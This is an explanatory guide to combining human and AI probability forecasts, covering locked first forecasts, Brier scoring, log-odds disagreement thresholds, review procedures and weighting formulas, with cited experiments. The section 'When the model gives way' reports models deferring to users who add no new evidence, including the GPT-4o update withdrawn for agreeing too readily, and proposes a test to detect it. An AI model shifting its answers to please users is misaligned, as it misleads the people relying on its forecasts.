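People who know they will see the model's answer as soon as they enter their own have little reason to work hard on theirs, since they can type 50% and wait. People can get through such tasks quickly. When Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, paid 531 laypeople to predict from short descriptions whether the police would rearrest offenders within three years of release, the median time per case was 10 seconds.

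A forecasting form should start with an empty box, because a default value can be mistaken for a forecast. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had veterinary radiologists enter the likelihood of each possible finding in an X-ray on a slider that started at 0%. About three-quarters of the entries stayed at 0%. Some radiologists surely meant 0%, but others may not have bothered to move the slider, and nobody can tell which.

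The main remedy is to score the first and final forecasts separately, and to make both scores count. If only the final forecast counts, a person who intends to follow the model loses nothing by entering an arbitrary number first. If the first forecast also receives a Brier score, someone who believes an event is 70% likely but enters 50% worsens their expected score by 0.04. Scoring both also shows how well the person forecasts without the model, and whether the person and model together beat the model alone.

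Rewarding forecasters for improving between their first and final forecasts would be a mistake, because they could earn the reward by deliberately entering a bad first forecast. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected Brier score of 0.21 if they enter 70% and 0.70 if they enter 0%, where lower is better. By entering 0% first and 70% afterwards, they would appear to improve by an average of 0.49 without learning anything.

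Carelessness takes a long time to show up in scores, because luck has a large effect on scores from a few dozen outcomes. On hard questions, it may never show up. In the rearrest study, accuracy was a poor guide to how much time people had spent, as many participants did about equally well and few beat the statistical tool. The team therefore also has to check the time stamps and read some of the reasons forecasters gave.

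### Effects on the final answer

Most of the experiments below on the order of human and AI judgements come from medicine, and none concerns forecasts of public events. Their results conflict.

The most favourable result is from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025), in which physicians thought aloud while diagnosing cases. Some got the AI's advice along with the clinical information, some got it after an initial diagnosis, and some got none. Those who got it after an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, and their confidence best matched how often they were right. Those without advice did worst. The physicians who diagnosed before seeing the advice had studied the clinical information more thoroughly, were better at telling good advice from bad, and gained more from good advice that contradicted them.

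*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, supports half of this finding. It reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation written by a language model.

The rearrest study found no such anchoring. Each participant judged 40 offenders. They learned the outcome for each of the first 14. For the other 26, they saw a statistical tool's prediction, either together with the offender's description or after making an initial judgement. The two groups did almost equally well. Surprisingly, the people who judged first ended up closer to the tool than those who saw its prediction from the start. One possible reason is that people notice when a prediction differs from a judgement they have just made,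 but can easily overlook one shown with the description when they spend only 10 seconds on a case. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, in which people who recorded their own answers first made better predictions.

Groups with the same overall accuracy can make different mistakes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses the rearrest data and separates the accuracy people lose by following the tool too much or too little overall from what they lose by following it on the wrong cases. People who judged first lost less from following the tool too much or too little, but slightly more from following it on the wrong cases. This casts doubt on the original conclusion that the order made no difference.

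Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, report the least favourable results. They define five protocols. In "foreclosure" people work without AI, and in "replacement" the AI works without people. "Traditional" support shows the AI's answer together with the case. "Inhibition" makes people record a decision before they see that answer, after which they may revise it. In "displacement" the first person never sees the AI's answer, and a second person decides if the two disagree. The researchers applied these definitions to four studies of medical diagnosis, with the following accuracy:

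| Protocol | Knee MRI | Heart tracings (ECG) | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreclosure (person alone) | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| Replacement (AI alone) | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Traditional (AI shown with the case) | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Inhibition (person records first) | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displacement (simulated) | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Only the MRI and ECG studies tested both orders, and in both, recording first led to much worse results. In the MRI study, 14 radiologists diagnosed half of 240 cases under each protocol, so part of the seven-point gap could come from one half being harder. In the ECG study, the researchers randomly split 44 medical professionals into two groups. The group that saw the AI's answer immediately beat the AI by 12 points, which is remarkable given that the other group got only 54% right on their own. The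 first group may have been better at reading ECGs to begin with, but nobody can check because they never recorded their own judgements.

Cabitza and colleagues also offer a formula for predicting accuracy when people record first:

accuracy = *HA* + [*H*(1 − *A*) + (1 − *H*)*A*]*r*

*H* is the person's accuracy alone, *A* is the AI's, and *r* is how often people are right about whether to trust the AI. The first term covers cases in which both are right, and the second covers disagreements that the person settles correctly. Used with similar formulas for the other protocols, this formula identified the most accurate protocol in all four studies. However, it is a poor forecast of accuracy under inhibition. With the published inputs, it gives 78% for the ECG study, where actual accuracy was 66%, and 77% for the X-ray study, where it was 88%. One weakness is that multiplying *H* by *A* assumes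 that people and the AI make independent errors.

### Whether committing first hardens people against good advice

One objection to recording the human forecast first is that people may then defend it. In the MRI study, radiologists who recorded their judgement first improved only from 76% to 77% accuracy after seeing an AI that was right 80% of the time.

*Who Goes First?* has the most detailed evidence. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each, with an AI that flagged the findings it rated as likely. Eleven saw the flags at once, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those eight made 10,560 judgements and changed 70 of them, or about 5% of the cases in which they had disagreed with the AI. They should have changed many more, at least by the study's standard of truth, which was the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists.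 By that standard, the AI was right on 94% of findings and they were right on 90%. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, so the AI must have been right in about two-thirds of those disagreements.

But most of this under-use came from a general reluctance to follow the AI, rather than from the order in which radiologists saw the flags. The eleven radiologists who saw the flags at once still disagreed with the AI on 9% of findings, and by the same arithmetic the AI was right in about two-thirds of those cases too. On the findings that radiologists usually agree about, this group was more accurate than the group that saw the flags later when the AI was right (96% against 94%), but less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

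The radiologists who committed first also doubted themselves less. When they saw a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group. For findings that needed urgent treatment, the figures were 9% and 22%. They called the AI useful on 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, though with so few people this difference could be due to chance. Both groups averaged just over three minutes an image. The second-opinion figures suggest that, in a forecasting team, the person who made the first forecast shouldn't decide whether anyone else looks at the question.

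This stubbornness has plausible explanations. Fogliato and colleagues cite a finding by Kirkebøen and others that people regret decisions more when they have reversed them, even if the reversal improved the outcome. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 rehabilitation physicians, argues that giving AI advice after an unaided decision makes contradictions more obvious and can threaten the identity of senior experts in particular. A well-known forecaster with a public record may feel similarly threatened.

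The objection doesn't always hold. In Yin and colleagues' study, physicians gained more from contradictory advice when they had diagnosed first. The orthopaedists in the X-ray study went from 79% to 88%, and their agreement with the AI rose from 61% to 75%. The kind of answer also matters. Participants in the rearrest study moved their probabilities substantially towards the tool's but rarely changed their yes/no answers. Someone who moves from 30% to 45% still answers no, but their squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.30 if the event happens. The 5% in the radiology study and the accuracy figures in the MRI and ECG studies are based on categorical answers, so they probably overstate how rigid people would be when they can adjust a probability by a few points.

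The person who records the first forecast need not set the final one. If the default rule is a simple average, a first forecast of 40% and a model forecast of 80% give 60%, even if the person would have stayed at 40%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining independent judgements, and one of its data sets is the half of the rearrest study in which people made their own prediction before seeing the tool's. The other half would not have been suitable, because those people saw the tool's prediction before they gave any answer.

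Cabitza and colleagues' displacement protocol also keeps the first judgement and takes the final decision away from the person who made it. It beat inhibition by ten points in the MRI study and by five in endoscopy, roughly matched it on X-rays, and did three points worse on ECGs, where a second reader was also likely to be wrong. The researchers simulated this protocol by drawing pairs of recorded first judgements at random, so the figures don't show how people would behave if they knew a colleague might settle the case.

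Using only locked first forecasts leaves out what people learn from the model. If the person learns of the confidential filing from the model's rationale, their 40% is out of date, and averaging it with the model's 80% gives 60%. Using their revised forecast of 70% instead gives 75%. The team can accept that revision with some confidence because the person named the fact and its effect on their forecast before seeing the model's number.

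## Measuring disagreement and finding its cause

Once the person and the model have each locked a forecast, the team can compare the two. They rarely match exactly, and nobody has time to investigate every difference. The team therefore needs a scale for measuring the difference and a threshold above which someone investigates. It should choose the scale and threshold before anyone sees the forecasts.

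### Percentage points or log-odds

The difference in percentage points can understate disagreement when forecasts are near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 97% and 90% are only 7 points apart, compared with 30 points for forecasts of 70% and 40%. But the first pair implies a 3% or 10% chance that the event won't happen, and a threefold difference in that chance can be a serious disagreement.

Log-odds give such differences more weight. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. If *h* is the first forecast and *m* is the model's, then

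gap = | ln(*h*/(1 − *h*)) − ln(*m*/(1 − *m*)) |

| Forecasts | Gap in points | Ratio of the odds | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 10 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 40% and 70% | 30 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| 90% and 97% | 7 | 3.6 | 1.28 |
| 40% and 80% | 40 | 6.0 | 1.79 |
| 99% and 99.9% | 0.9 | 10.1 | 2.31 |

The log-odds gap between two forecasts, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their odds, measures how much evidence separates them. By Bayes' rule, someone at 40% should move to 70% on learning something that is 3.5 times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Moving from 90% to 97% takes evidence of about the same strength.

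Percentage points suit a team for which an error of a given size does the same harm anywhere on the scale. An error of 30 points adds 0.09 to an expected Brier score, and an error of 7 points adds only 0.005. Log-odds are better when the ratio between two small probabilities matters. An insurer that charges $3 per $100 of cover for a risk that is really 10% will pay out more than three times what it collects, while one that charges $40 for a risk that is really 70% will pay out less than twice as much as it collects. Log-odds also help a team that wants one threshold for all its questions, since people tend to ask about very unlikely events only when those events would cause large losses.

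The scale works badly at the extremes. The gap between 99% and 99.9% is the largest in the table but may only reflect how people round, and a forecast of 100% makes the gap infinite. A simple fix when calculating the gap is to treat forecasts above 99% as 99% and those below 1% as 1%.

Neither scale accounts for the decision that depends on the forecast. Suppose a client can pay $50,000 for full protection against a loss of $1 million. Paying is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above 5%. Forecasts of 40% and 70% both justify paying, but 3% and 10% lead to opposite decisions. A team that knows the client's cut-off should also flag questions where the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of it, unless both are so close to it that the choice hardly matters.

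### Setting the threshold

Lowering the disagreement threshold catches more mistakes but creates more work. A hypothetical team forecasts 100 questions a month. On 90 of them, the person and the model differ only through ordinary variation in judgement. On the other ten, one of them has made a mistake, such as misreading the question. The differences, measured in log-odds, are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the ordinary questions and 1.5 for those with a mistake.

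| Threshold (log-odds) | Questions flagged | Mistakes flagged | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.9 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| 1.0 | 9.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 6.8 |

Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.5 adds about 27 reviews and catches 2.3 more mistakes. At half an hour per review, each extra mistake takes nearly six hours to find. That may be worth the time for a team that advises on large investments, but not for one that writes a newsletter.

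A team won't know these standard deviations at the start. It can begin with a threshold that flags as many questions as it has time to review, record which reviews find a mistake, and adjust the threshold accordingly. It should also check how much the model's forecast varies when nothing has changed. If repeated runs on one question range from 65% to 85%, which is 1.1 in log-odds, a low threshold will mostly flag noise unless the team averages several runs.

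No disagreement threshold will flag a question on which the person and the model make the same mistake, so the team also has to review a few unflagged questions at random.

### Finding the cause of a gap

The reviewer should first check whether the person and the model interpreted the question's wording the same way. Suppose the question is whether a central bank will cut its interest rate at its June meeting, and the person gives 35% while the model gives 75%. The model's rationale shows that it also counted a cut at the May meeting as a yes. A fresh run with the correct reading gives 40%, and the gap in log-odds falls from 1.72 to 0.21.

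If both sides read the question the same way, the reviewer lists the facts each used, with dates. In a Senate race, for example, the model might give a candidate 80% and the person 50%. The person read this morning that the candidate is under investigation, but the model's newest article is two days old. When rerun with the missing article, the model gives 58%, which leaves a gap of 0.32 in log-odds. The person should also see any article that only the model found.

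A model that barely changes its forecast after receiving the article may be reacting too little. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) paired Metaculus questions with later headlines to make 1,613 test cases, and compared each model's change of forecast with the Metaculus community's. The best model matched the community's direction (up, down or unchanged) in 35% of cases. When the researchers asked only for the direction, the best result rose to 49%, so models seem better at judging which way news should move a forecast than at turning it into a probability.

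This test was harsh, because the models had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10 while even a tiny change in the community's forecast counted as a change. A model could be marked wrong for keeping the same answer when the scale was too coarse to show a shift of one percentage point. The models were also very small by current standards, so a team should test its own model, for example by giving it old questions with and without a decisive piece of news.

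Supplying missing facts can help people too. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026), groups of four or five baseball fans discussed upcoming games in a chat. In half the discussions, an AI agent looked for gaps in what the group knew, searched the internet and posted what it found, without giving an opinion. Groups picked the winner 76.4% of the time with the agent, against 60.0% without it, and their average error was 25% lower. The agent made no significant difference to their predictions of the number of runs.

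Most of the researchers work for the company that makes the chat platform. The gain on winners was no longer statistically significant when they analysed both kinds of question together (*p* = 0.073). The agent could search the whole internet, so it may have passed on betting odds or expert picks, which would be closer to giving the group a forecast than to filling a gap in its knowledge.

A person and a model with the same facts may still have started from different base rates. Suppose the question is whether regulators will approve a merger. The person starts from all announced mergers, of which 90% go through, and the model starts from mergers that received an in-depth investigation, of which 60% do. The latest news halves the odds in both forecasts. The person's odds fall from 9 to 4.5, or 82%, and the model's fall from 1.5 to 0.75, or 43%. The base rates account for the whole gap of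 1.79 in log-odds. The reviewer can then ask which group of past mergers this one resembles. If it is already under in-depth investigation, the model's group is the better match.

The remaining possibility is that the two sides weigh the same evidence differently. Suppose both forecasts start at 60% and both take into account the regulator's request for more documents. The person thinks such requests are routine and stays at 60%. The model treats the request as four times as likely when a regulator is going to block a merger as when it is going to approve one, which lowers its forecast to 27%. The reviewer can look up how often such requests came before past blocks. If nobody has kept those records, the disagreement may have to remain unresolved.

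Log-odds make it easier to separate disagreement about the base rate from disagreement about the evidence, because the log-odds of a forecast are the log-odds of its base rate plus an amount for the evidence. If the person and the model each give a base rate, the reviewer can subtract the gap between their base rates from the gap between their forecasts, both in log-odds, to see how much of the disagreement comes from the evidence.

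Finally, each side states what would change its forecast. The person did this before seeing the model's number, and the team can include the same question in the model's prompt. If both forecasts would rise above 80% once the regulator's staff recommended approval, the team knows to wait for that recommendation. The model's explanation may not describe what produced its number, but the reviewer can test it by removing a fact it cites and running the model again. If the forecast hardly changes, that fact probably wasn't the cause.

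### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers have long used similar steps with groups of people, because groups that discuss freely often fail to use what their members know. Rowe and Wright (1996) call this "process loss" and give poor communication as one cause. The best-known remedy is the Delphi method, in which participants answer a questionnaire anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers, sometimes with reasons, and then answer again. After two or more rounds, the organiser combines the final answers statistically.

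*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviews experiments comparing Delphi with other methods. Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of independent answers in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than groups that discussed the question freely in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. These counts don't measure how large the improvements were, and many of the experiments used simplified versions of Delphi. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, so a team probably doesn't need to copy every detail of Delphi.

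The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer version that gives discussion a larger role. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, experts in natural resource management each gave a best estimate with upper and lower limits. They then saw and discussed the group's results and revised their estimates privately. The organisers averaged the revised estimates, so nobody had to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* explains that discussion under IDEA lets participants clarify ambiguous terms and share information, while their scores stay anonymous in both rounds to reduce peer pressure.

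IDEA has a shorter record. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* mentions early studies in which it did well compared with prediction markets. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by researchers who helped develop IDEA, reports accurate predictions of which scientific findings would replicate. Other studies found that discussion improved experts' calibration (how closely their probabilities match the frequency of events) even when they all had the same background material. This suggests that people gain from hearing how others weigh the evidence as well as from new facts.

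A human–AI team can copy the private first forecasts, the exchange of reasons, the private second forecasts and the formula. It can't copy the anonymity if it has only two members. In a larger team, the organiser could list the model's reasons among everyone else's without saying which are the model's, so that people judge them on their merits.

### Tests of discussion with a model

The closest test of the full procedure is in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which asked people to predict whether a university would admit applicants for graduate study, rather than to forecast public events. Everyone who worked with the AI made a prediction before seeing the AI's. One group then received the AI's recommendation with an explanation. The other group had also entered how many percentage points each part of the application added to or took from the chance of admission.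 They then saw the AI's figures next to their own and discussed the differences with a chatbot.

People in the discussion group were right 59.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who received only the explained recommendation. They followed the AI's wrong recommendations less often (47% against 65%) but rejected its correct ones about as often (32% against 29%). The discussion therefore seems to have made people more selective rather than more distrustful of the AI in general.

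However, the discussion group was not significantly more accurate than people who worked without AI. Each person judged only four invented applications, which the researchers chose because they were hard, and the AI was right on about half of them. The study also can't separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of working through the application item by item.

Comparing item by item also exposes judgements that an overall recommendation hides. The AI in this study added 11 points for applicants from the United States and subtracted 4 for those from Asia, a bias from its training data. Someone who saw only its overall forecast would have had no reason to question those adjustments.

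Evidence from real forecasting questions comes from discussions among AI models. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave 202 resolved Metaculus questions to groups of three models. Each model made a forecast, read the other two forecasts and the reasons for them, and forecast again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, while others used three copies of one model. The models in a group either all had the same background information or each had a different part of it.

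The researchers scored each group's median by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A lower score is better.

| Group | Log loss before | Log loss after | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models, divided information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Same model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
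| Same model, divided information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The statistically significant improvement is like raising the probability given to the right answer from 60.6% to 61.8%. Schneider and Schramm didn't correct for running four tests, and with a standard correction the improvement would no longer be significant. But the pattern is plausible, because copies of one model are likely to share mistakes and so have little to correct in each other. Unexpectedly, the background information didn't improve the forecasts, so we can't tell from this experiment what models gain by exchanging useful facts. No people took part, but a person and a model are more like a group of different models than like copies of one, so the result is mildly encouraging for human–AI teams.

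### Creating disagreement when there is none

If the person and the model agree on an important question, the team can ask a second model to argue the other side. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 120 small groups who predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw an AI's prediction and discussed the case. In four of the experiment's five versions, a chatbot argued against either the AI or the group's majority. It either raised objections once at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

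Only the chatbot that argued against the AI throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points. This could easily be luck, given a *p*-value of 0.047 and four versions tested. None of the chatbots significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong. The gain also came mainly from cases similar to those in the AI's training data. Groups most needed to doubt the AI on defendants unlike those in the data, because it was least accurate there.

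The groups that made the most accurate decisions thought they had done worst. They also rated their teammates' information as less precise and less useful than groups without a chatbot did. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) studied groups with junior members. One junior member felt less isolated because a chatbot also disagreed with the majority. Another thought it wasn't worth the energy if the decision came out the same.

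Teams should probably use a devil's advocate only for high-stakes questions on which everyone agrees. They should judge it by whether it turns up a checkable fact, because a language model will write objections to anything on request. The prompt in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a study of groups choosing between job applicants, is a reasonable template. It has the model identify the group's favourite and argue for a rival in no more than 75 words, without inventing facts.

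### When the model gives way

A discussion can also end because the model stops disagreeing. Ma and colleagues built this into their system, which updated the AI's opinion of each part of an application as follows:

new opinion = [(1 − *U*) × AI's opinion + *S* × person's opinion] / (1 − *U* + *S*)

*U* is the AI's uncertainty and *S* is the strength of the person's argument, both from 0 to 1. A language model rates the argument's strength on qualities such as clarity, logic and evidence. Suppose the AI thinks an applicant's grades add 13 points to the chance of admission and the person thinks they subtract 5. If *U* is 0.2 and *S* is 0.8, the formula gives the two opinions equal weight and the AI's estimate moves to +4. After another argument with the same rating, it moves to −0.5. The formula can only move the AI towards the person, so a confident, well-written mistake moves it as far as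 a good correction with the same rating.

Ordinary chatbots may do something similar without a formula. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model agree with users too readily. That episode concerned everyday conversation, and none of the experiments above measured how far a current model shifts its probability when a user states a different one.

There is little evidence that models make good use of a human forecast either. Yuan and colleagues added the Metaculus community's forecast to their models' prompts and found no measurable improvement, even though the community was their benchmark. GPT-4.5 made the opposite mistake and nearly copied market prices. Neither result shows what a leading model does with one colleague's forecast.

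A team can test its own model by asking the same question in two fresh sessions, one of which mentions that a colleague forecasts 40%. If the model forecasts 80% without the remark and 68% with it, its forecast has moved 30% of the way to the colleague's. Some movement is reasonable, because a good forecaster's number is evidence. But if the user then writes only "I still think it's 40%" and the forecast moves again, the model is deferring to the user, who has added no new evidence.

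The model's locked forecast should therefore stay on file even if the model gives a different one during discussion. If the change seems to be due to a fact raised there, the reviewer puts that fact into a fresh session that doesn't contain the person's forecast. If the new forecast also moves, the fact probably caused the change. If it is still 80%, the disagreement remains, even if the discussion ended in agreement.

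### Reporting a disagreement that survives

If a large gap remains after the review, the decision-maker should see both forecasts and the reasons for them. The team still issues one final forecast, using its default rule or a tie-breaker, but that number alone can hide a disagreement that matters to the decision.

Suppose a client can spend $500,000 preparing for a company's stock-market listing. The preparation will bring in $1 million if the company files by the deadline and nothing if it doesn't. The person forecasts a 40% chance that the company will file in time, and the model forecasts 80%. At their average of 60%, the expected profit is $100,000, so the client would go ahead.

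But the person's and the model's forecasts differ because it is unclear whether the company has already made a confidential filing, and the answer will come out next week. If it has, both forecasts would be 80%, and if it hasn't, both would be 40%. The two cases are equally likely. A client who waits will spend the money only if the company has filed, so the expected profit is half of $300,000, or $150,000. That is $50,000 more than the expected profit from spending now, if the delay costs nothing. If the two possible forecasts had been 58% and 62%, the average would still have been 60%, but the client would have spent the money either way and gained nothing by waiting.

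The report to the client can be short: "Our final forecast is 60%. Our analyst's forecast is 40% because the finance chief has just left. The model's is 80% because it assumes the company has already filed confidentially. We expect to know by Friday."

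## Combining the two forecasts by a formula

A review may bring the two forecasts closer, but it rarely makes them identical, and the team still has to issue one number. If the person's forecast is 40% and the model's is 80%, a formula chosen in advance can produce the final forecast without resolving the disagreement. The simplest default rule is a weighted average, which requires the team to decide how much weight to give the person's forecast.

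### How much weight the person deserves

Let *w* be the weight on the person's first forecast:

final forecast = *w* × first forecast + (1 − *w*) × model's forecast

An error here is a forecast minus the outcome. The person's root-mean-square error, *H*, is the square root of their Brier score, and *M* is the same quantity for the model. The error correlation is *r*. (Strictly, *r* is the average product of the two errors divided by *HM*, which equals the ordinary correlation if neither side leans towards yes or no.) The final forecast's error is the same weighted average of the two errors, so squaring it and averaging over questions gives

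mean squared error = *w*²*H*² + (1 − *w*)²*M*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rHM*

This is lowest where its slope with respect to *w* is zero:

*w* = (*M*² − *rHM*) / (*H*² + *M*² − 2*rHM*)

The denominator is the mean squared difference between the two forecasts, so it is positive unless they are always identical. The numerator is positive only if

*r* < *M*/*H*

A person who is less accurate than the model can still improve the team's forecast if their errors differ enough from the model's. The less accurate the person is, the more their errors have to differ.

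If the model's root-mean-square error is 0.30 and the person's is 0.36, their Brier scores are 0.090 and 0.130. The combined forecast should give the person some weight if the correlation between their errors is below 0.30/0.36 = 0.83.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the person | Score with the best weight | Score with a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.053 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.078 | 0.082 |
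| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.087 | 0.093 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.090 | 0.098 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the person is clearly the worse forecaster but lowers the team's score from 0.090 to 0.078. At 0.9, the person adds nothing, and a plain average does real damage. (The formula actually gives a weight of −0.29 at 0.9, which means moving away from the person's forecast. That would improve the score by only 0.002, and only if the team knew the correlation almost exactly, so it is safer to stop at zero.)

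Two forecasts' errors can be highly correlated only because both forecasts face the same outcome, and averaging can still help in that case. Suppose chance adds 0.10 to each forecaster's score, and independent 20-point misjudgements add another 0.04. Each scores 0.14, and their errors have a correlation of 0.10/0.14 = 0.71. Averaging the forecasts improves the score to 0.12. The formula handles this correctly because chance raises *H* and *M* as well as *r*. Whether averaging helps depends on how *r* compares with *M*/*H* on the same questions.

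### How anchoring removes the person's contribution

Suppose the person in this example now looks at the model's forecast first and adjusts it by about 10 points, in directions unrelated to the truth. Their score improves from 0.130 to 0.090 + 0.10² = 0.100. But their error is now 0.316 and its correlation with the model's error is 0.95, which equals *M*/*H*, so the best weight on their forecast is zero.

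The team's score goes from 0.078 back to 0.090, although the person has become a better forecaster by the usual measure. The person's forecast is now the model's forecast plus noise, so it gives the team no new information.

A team can't reliably work out someone's original forecast from an anchored one, because people don't move toward the model's forecast by a constant fraction. If someone always moved exactly halfway, the team could calculate where they started. But in the SAGE tournament, for example, people gave the model more weight when it confirmed what they already thought. Rounding loses information too. The 76% and 79% in the earlier example, which came from very different views, both become 80% when rounded to the nearest ten. The formula should therefore use the locked first forecast, or a revision with a recorded reason.

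### Choosing a formula

A team can use an equal average, an average in log-odds, or weights based on track records or stated confidence.

| Method | Result for 40% (person) and 80% (model) | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 60% | None |
| Average in log-odds | 62% | None, but forecasts of 0% and 100% need a cap |
| Weights from track records | 67% at a weight of 0.32 on the person | Outcomes for dozens or hundreds of questions with both forecasts on file |
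| Weights from confidence | 53% if the person is twice as confident as the model | A confidence rating for each forecast, and outcomes showing that confidence goes with accuracy |

Averaging in log-odds gives extreme forecasts more influence than a plain average does. For forecasts of 50% and 1%, the plain average is 25.5%, while the log-odds average is 9%. The extra influence is sensible if the 1% rests on strong evidence that the other forecaster lacks, but harmful if the 1% comes from misreading the question. A team that uses this method should therefore review large gaps between the forecasts before applying it.

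Track records are the obvious basis for weights. For each resolved question, the team subtracts the model's forecast from the outcome and from the first forecast. It then regresses the first difference on the second without a constant, and the slope is *w*.

Luck affects the slope a great deal. In the example with a best weight of 0.32, estimating the weight from 50 resolved questions would give a 95% range of roughly 0.09 to 0.55. Even so, the estimated weight would on average beat an equal one after about 22 questions, because the person and the model differ so much in accuracy. If the person's error were 0.32 instead of 0.36, the best weight would be 0.44, and an estimated weight would need about 180 questions to beat a weight of 0.5.

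These counts apply to unrelated questions, and ten questions about the same election provide far less evidence than ten unrelated ones. The team also has to start a new record whenever it changes its model. Testing the new model on old questions is a poor substitute, because the model may have learned the answers in training. A reasonable compromise is to start with a weight of 0.5 and move towards the estimated weight as outcomes come in, for instance by treating the 0.5 as if it came from 50 earlier questions.

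An equally weighted average is hard to beat in practice. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) cites its strong record in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, but notes that it adapts slowly to shocks and that the experts often all miss in the same direction.

But equal weights do badly when one forecaster is much better than the other. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that, in a contest to predict the success of new ventures, combining the best human's forecasts with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than using Gemini's alone. Adding more people or models didn't help either. Part of Gemini's lead comes from choosing the best forecaster after the results were known, whereas a team has to choose beforehand.

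### Weighting by confidence

A weight based on track record is the same for every question, although the person may know a lot about one company and nothing about the next. Confidence ratings let the weight vary from question to question. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a task in which neuroscientists and language models tried to tell a real research abstract from a version with altered results. The task is closer to predicting how an experiment turned out than to forecasting public events.

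The 171 neuroscientists each judged three of the 100 abstracts and rated their confidence on a slider. The models were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The researchers took each model's choice to be the version whose wording it found less surprising, and its confidence to be the difference in surprise between the two. They then combined the judgements by logistic regression:

probability that the first version is real = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*ₕ*x*ₕ + *b*ₘ*x*ₘ))

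Here *x*ₕ is the person's confidence, positive if they chose the first version and negative if they chose the second, and *x*ₘ is the same for the model. The researchers fitted *a*, *b*ₕ and *b*ₘ on 99 abstracts and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for every abstract. If a side's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, its *b* is small.

Adding a person improved all seven possible teams of models, even though the models were slightly more accurate than the people. People and models both tended to be right when they were confident, and they found different abstracts difficult. The evidence is weaker than the reported *p*-value of below 0.0001 suggests, because all seven comparisons reuse the same human answers. Yáñez and colleagues chose models and abstracts to keep the gap between people and models small, since a far better model might leave a person with nothing to add.

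A forecasting team can adapt the method by using the log-odds of each forecast as *x*. A forecast of 50% then expresses no confidence either way, and one of 95% expresses high confidence. If *a* is zero and both *b*s are 0.5, the result is the plain average of the two log-odds. Fitting *a* and the *b*s takes data, however, and Yáñez and colleagues had about 500 human judgements. With a few dozen outcomes, confidence weighting mostly means following the more confident forecaster, who may have noticed fewer problems.

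### When to push the result away from 50%

Averaging can be too cautious when the person and the model have different evidence. Suppose both start with a forecast of 50%. The person learns a fact that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't, and moves to 80%. The model finds a separate fact of the same strength and also moves to 80%. Their average is 80%, but someone who knew both facts would multiply the starting odds by 16 and forecast 94%. If both had found the same fact, 80% would be right.

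The usual correction, called extremising, multiplies the log-odds of the combined forecast by a number *α* above 1. With *α* = 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%. The correction should be larger when the forecasters have more evidence that they don't share. If a person and a model have read the same ten articles, their combined forecast needs little or no correction.

Extremising the average away from 50% is a mistake if the base rate is far from 50%. Suppose only 10% of such events happen, and the person and the model each find a separate fact that multiplies the odds by four. Each then forecasts 31%. Together the facts justify 64%, but extremising would push the average below 31%. The team should ask each side for its base rate and push the average away from that.

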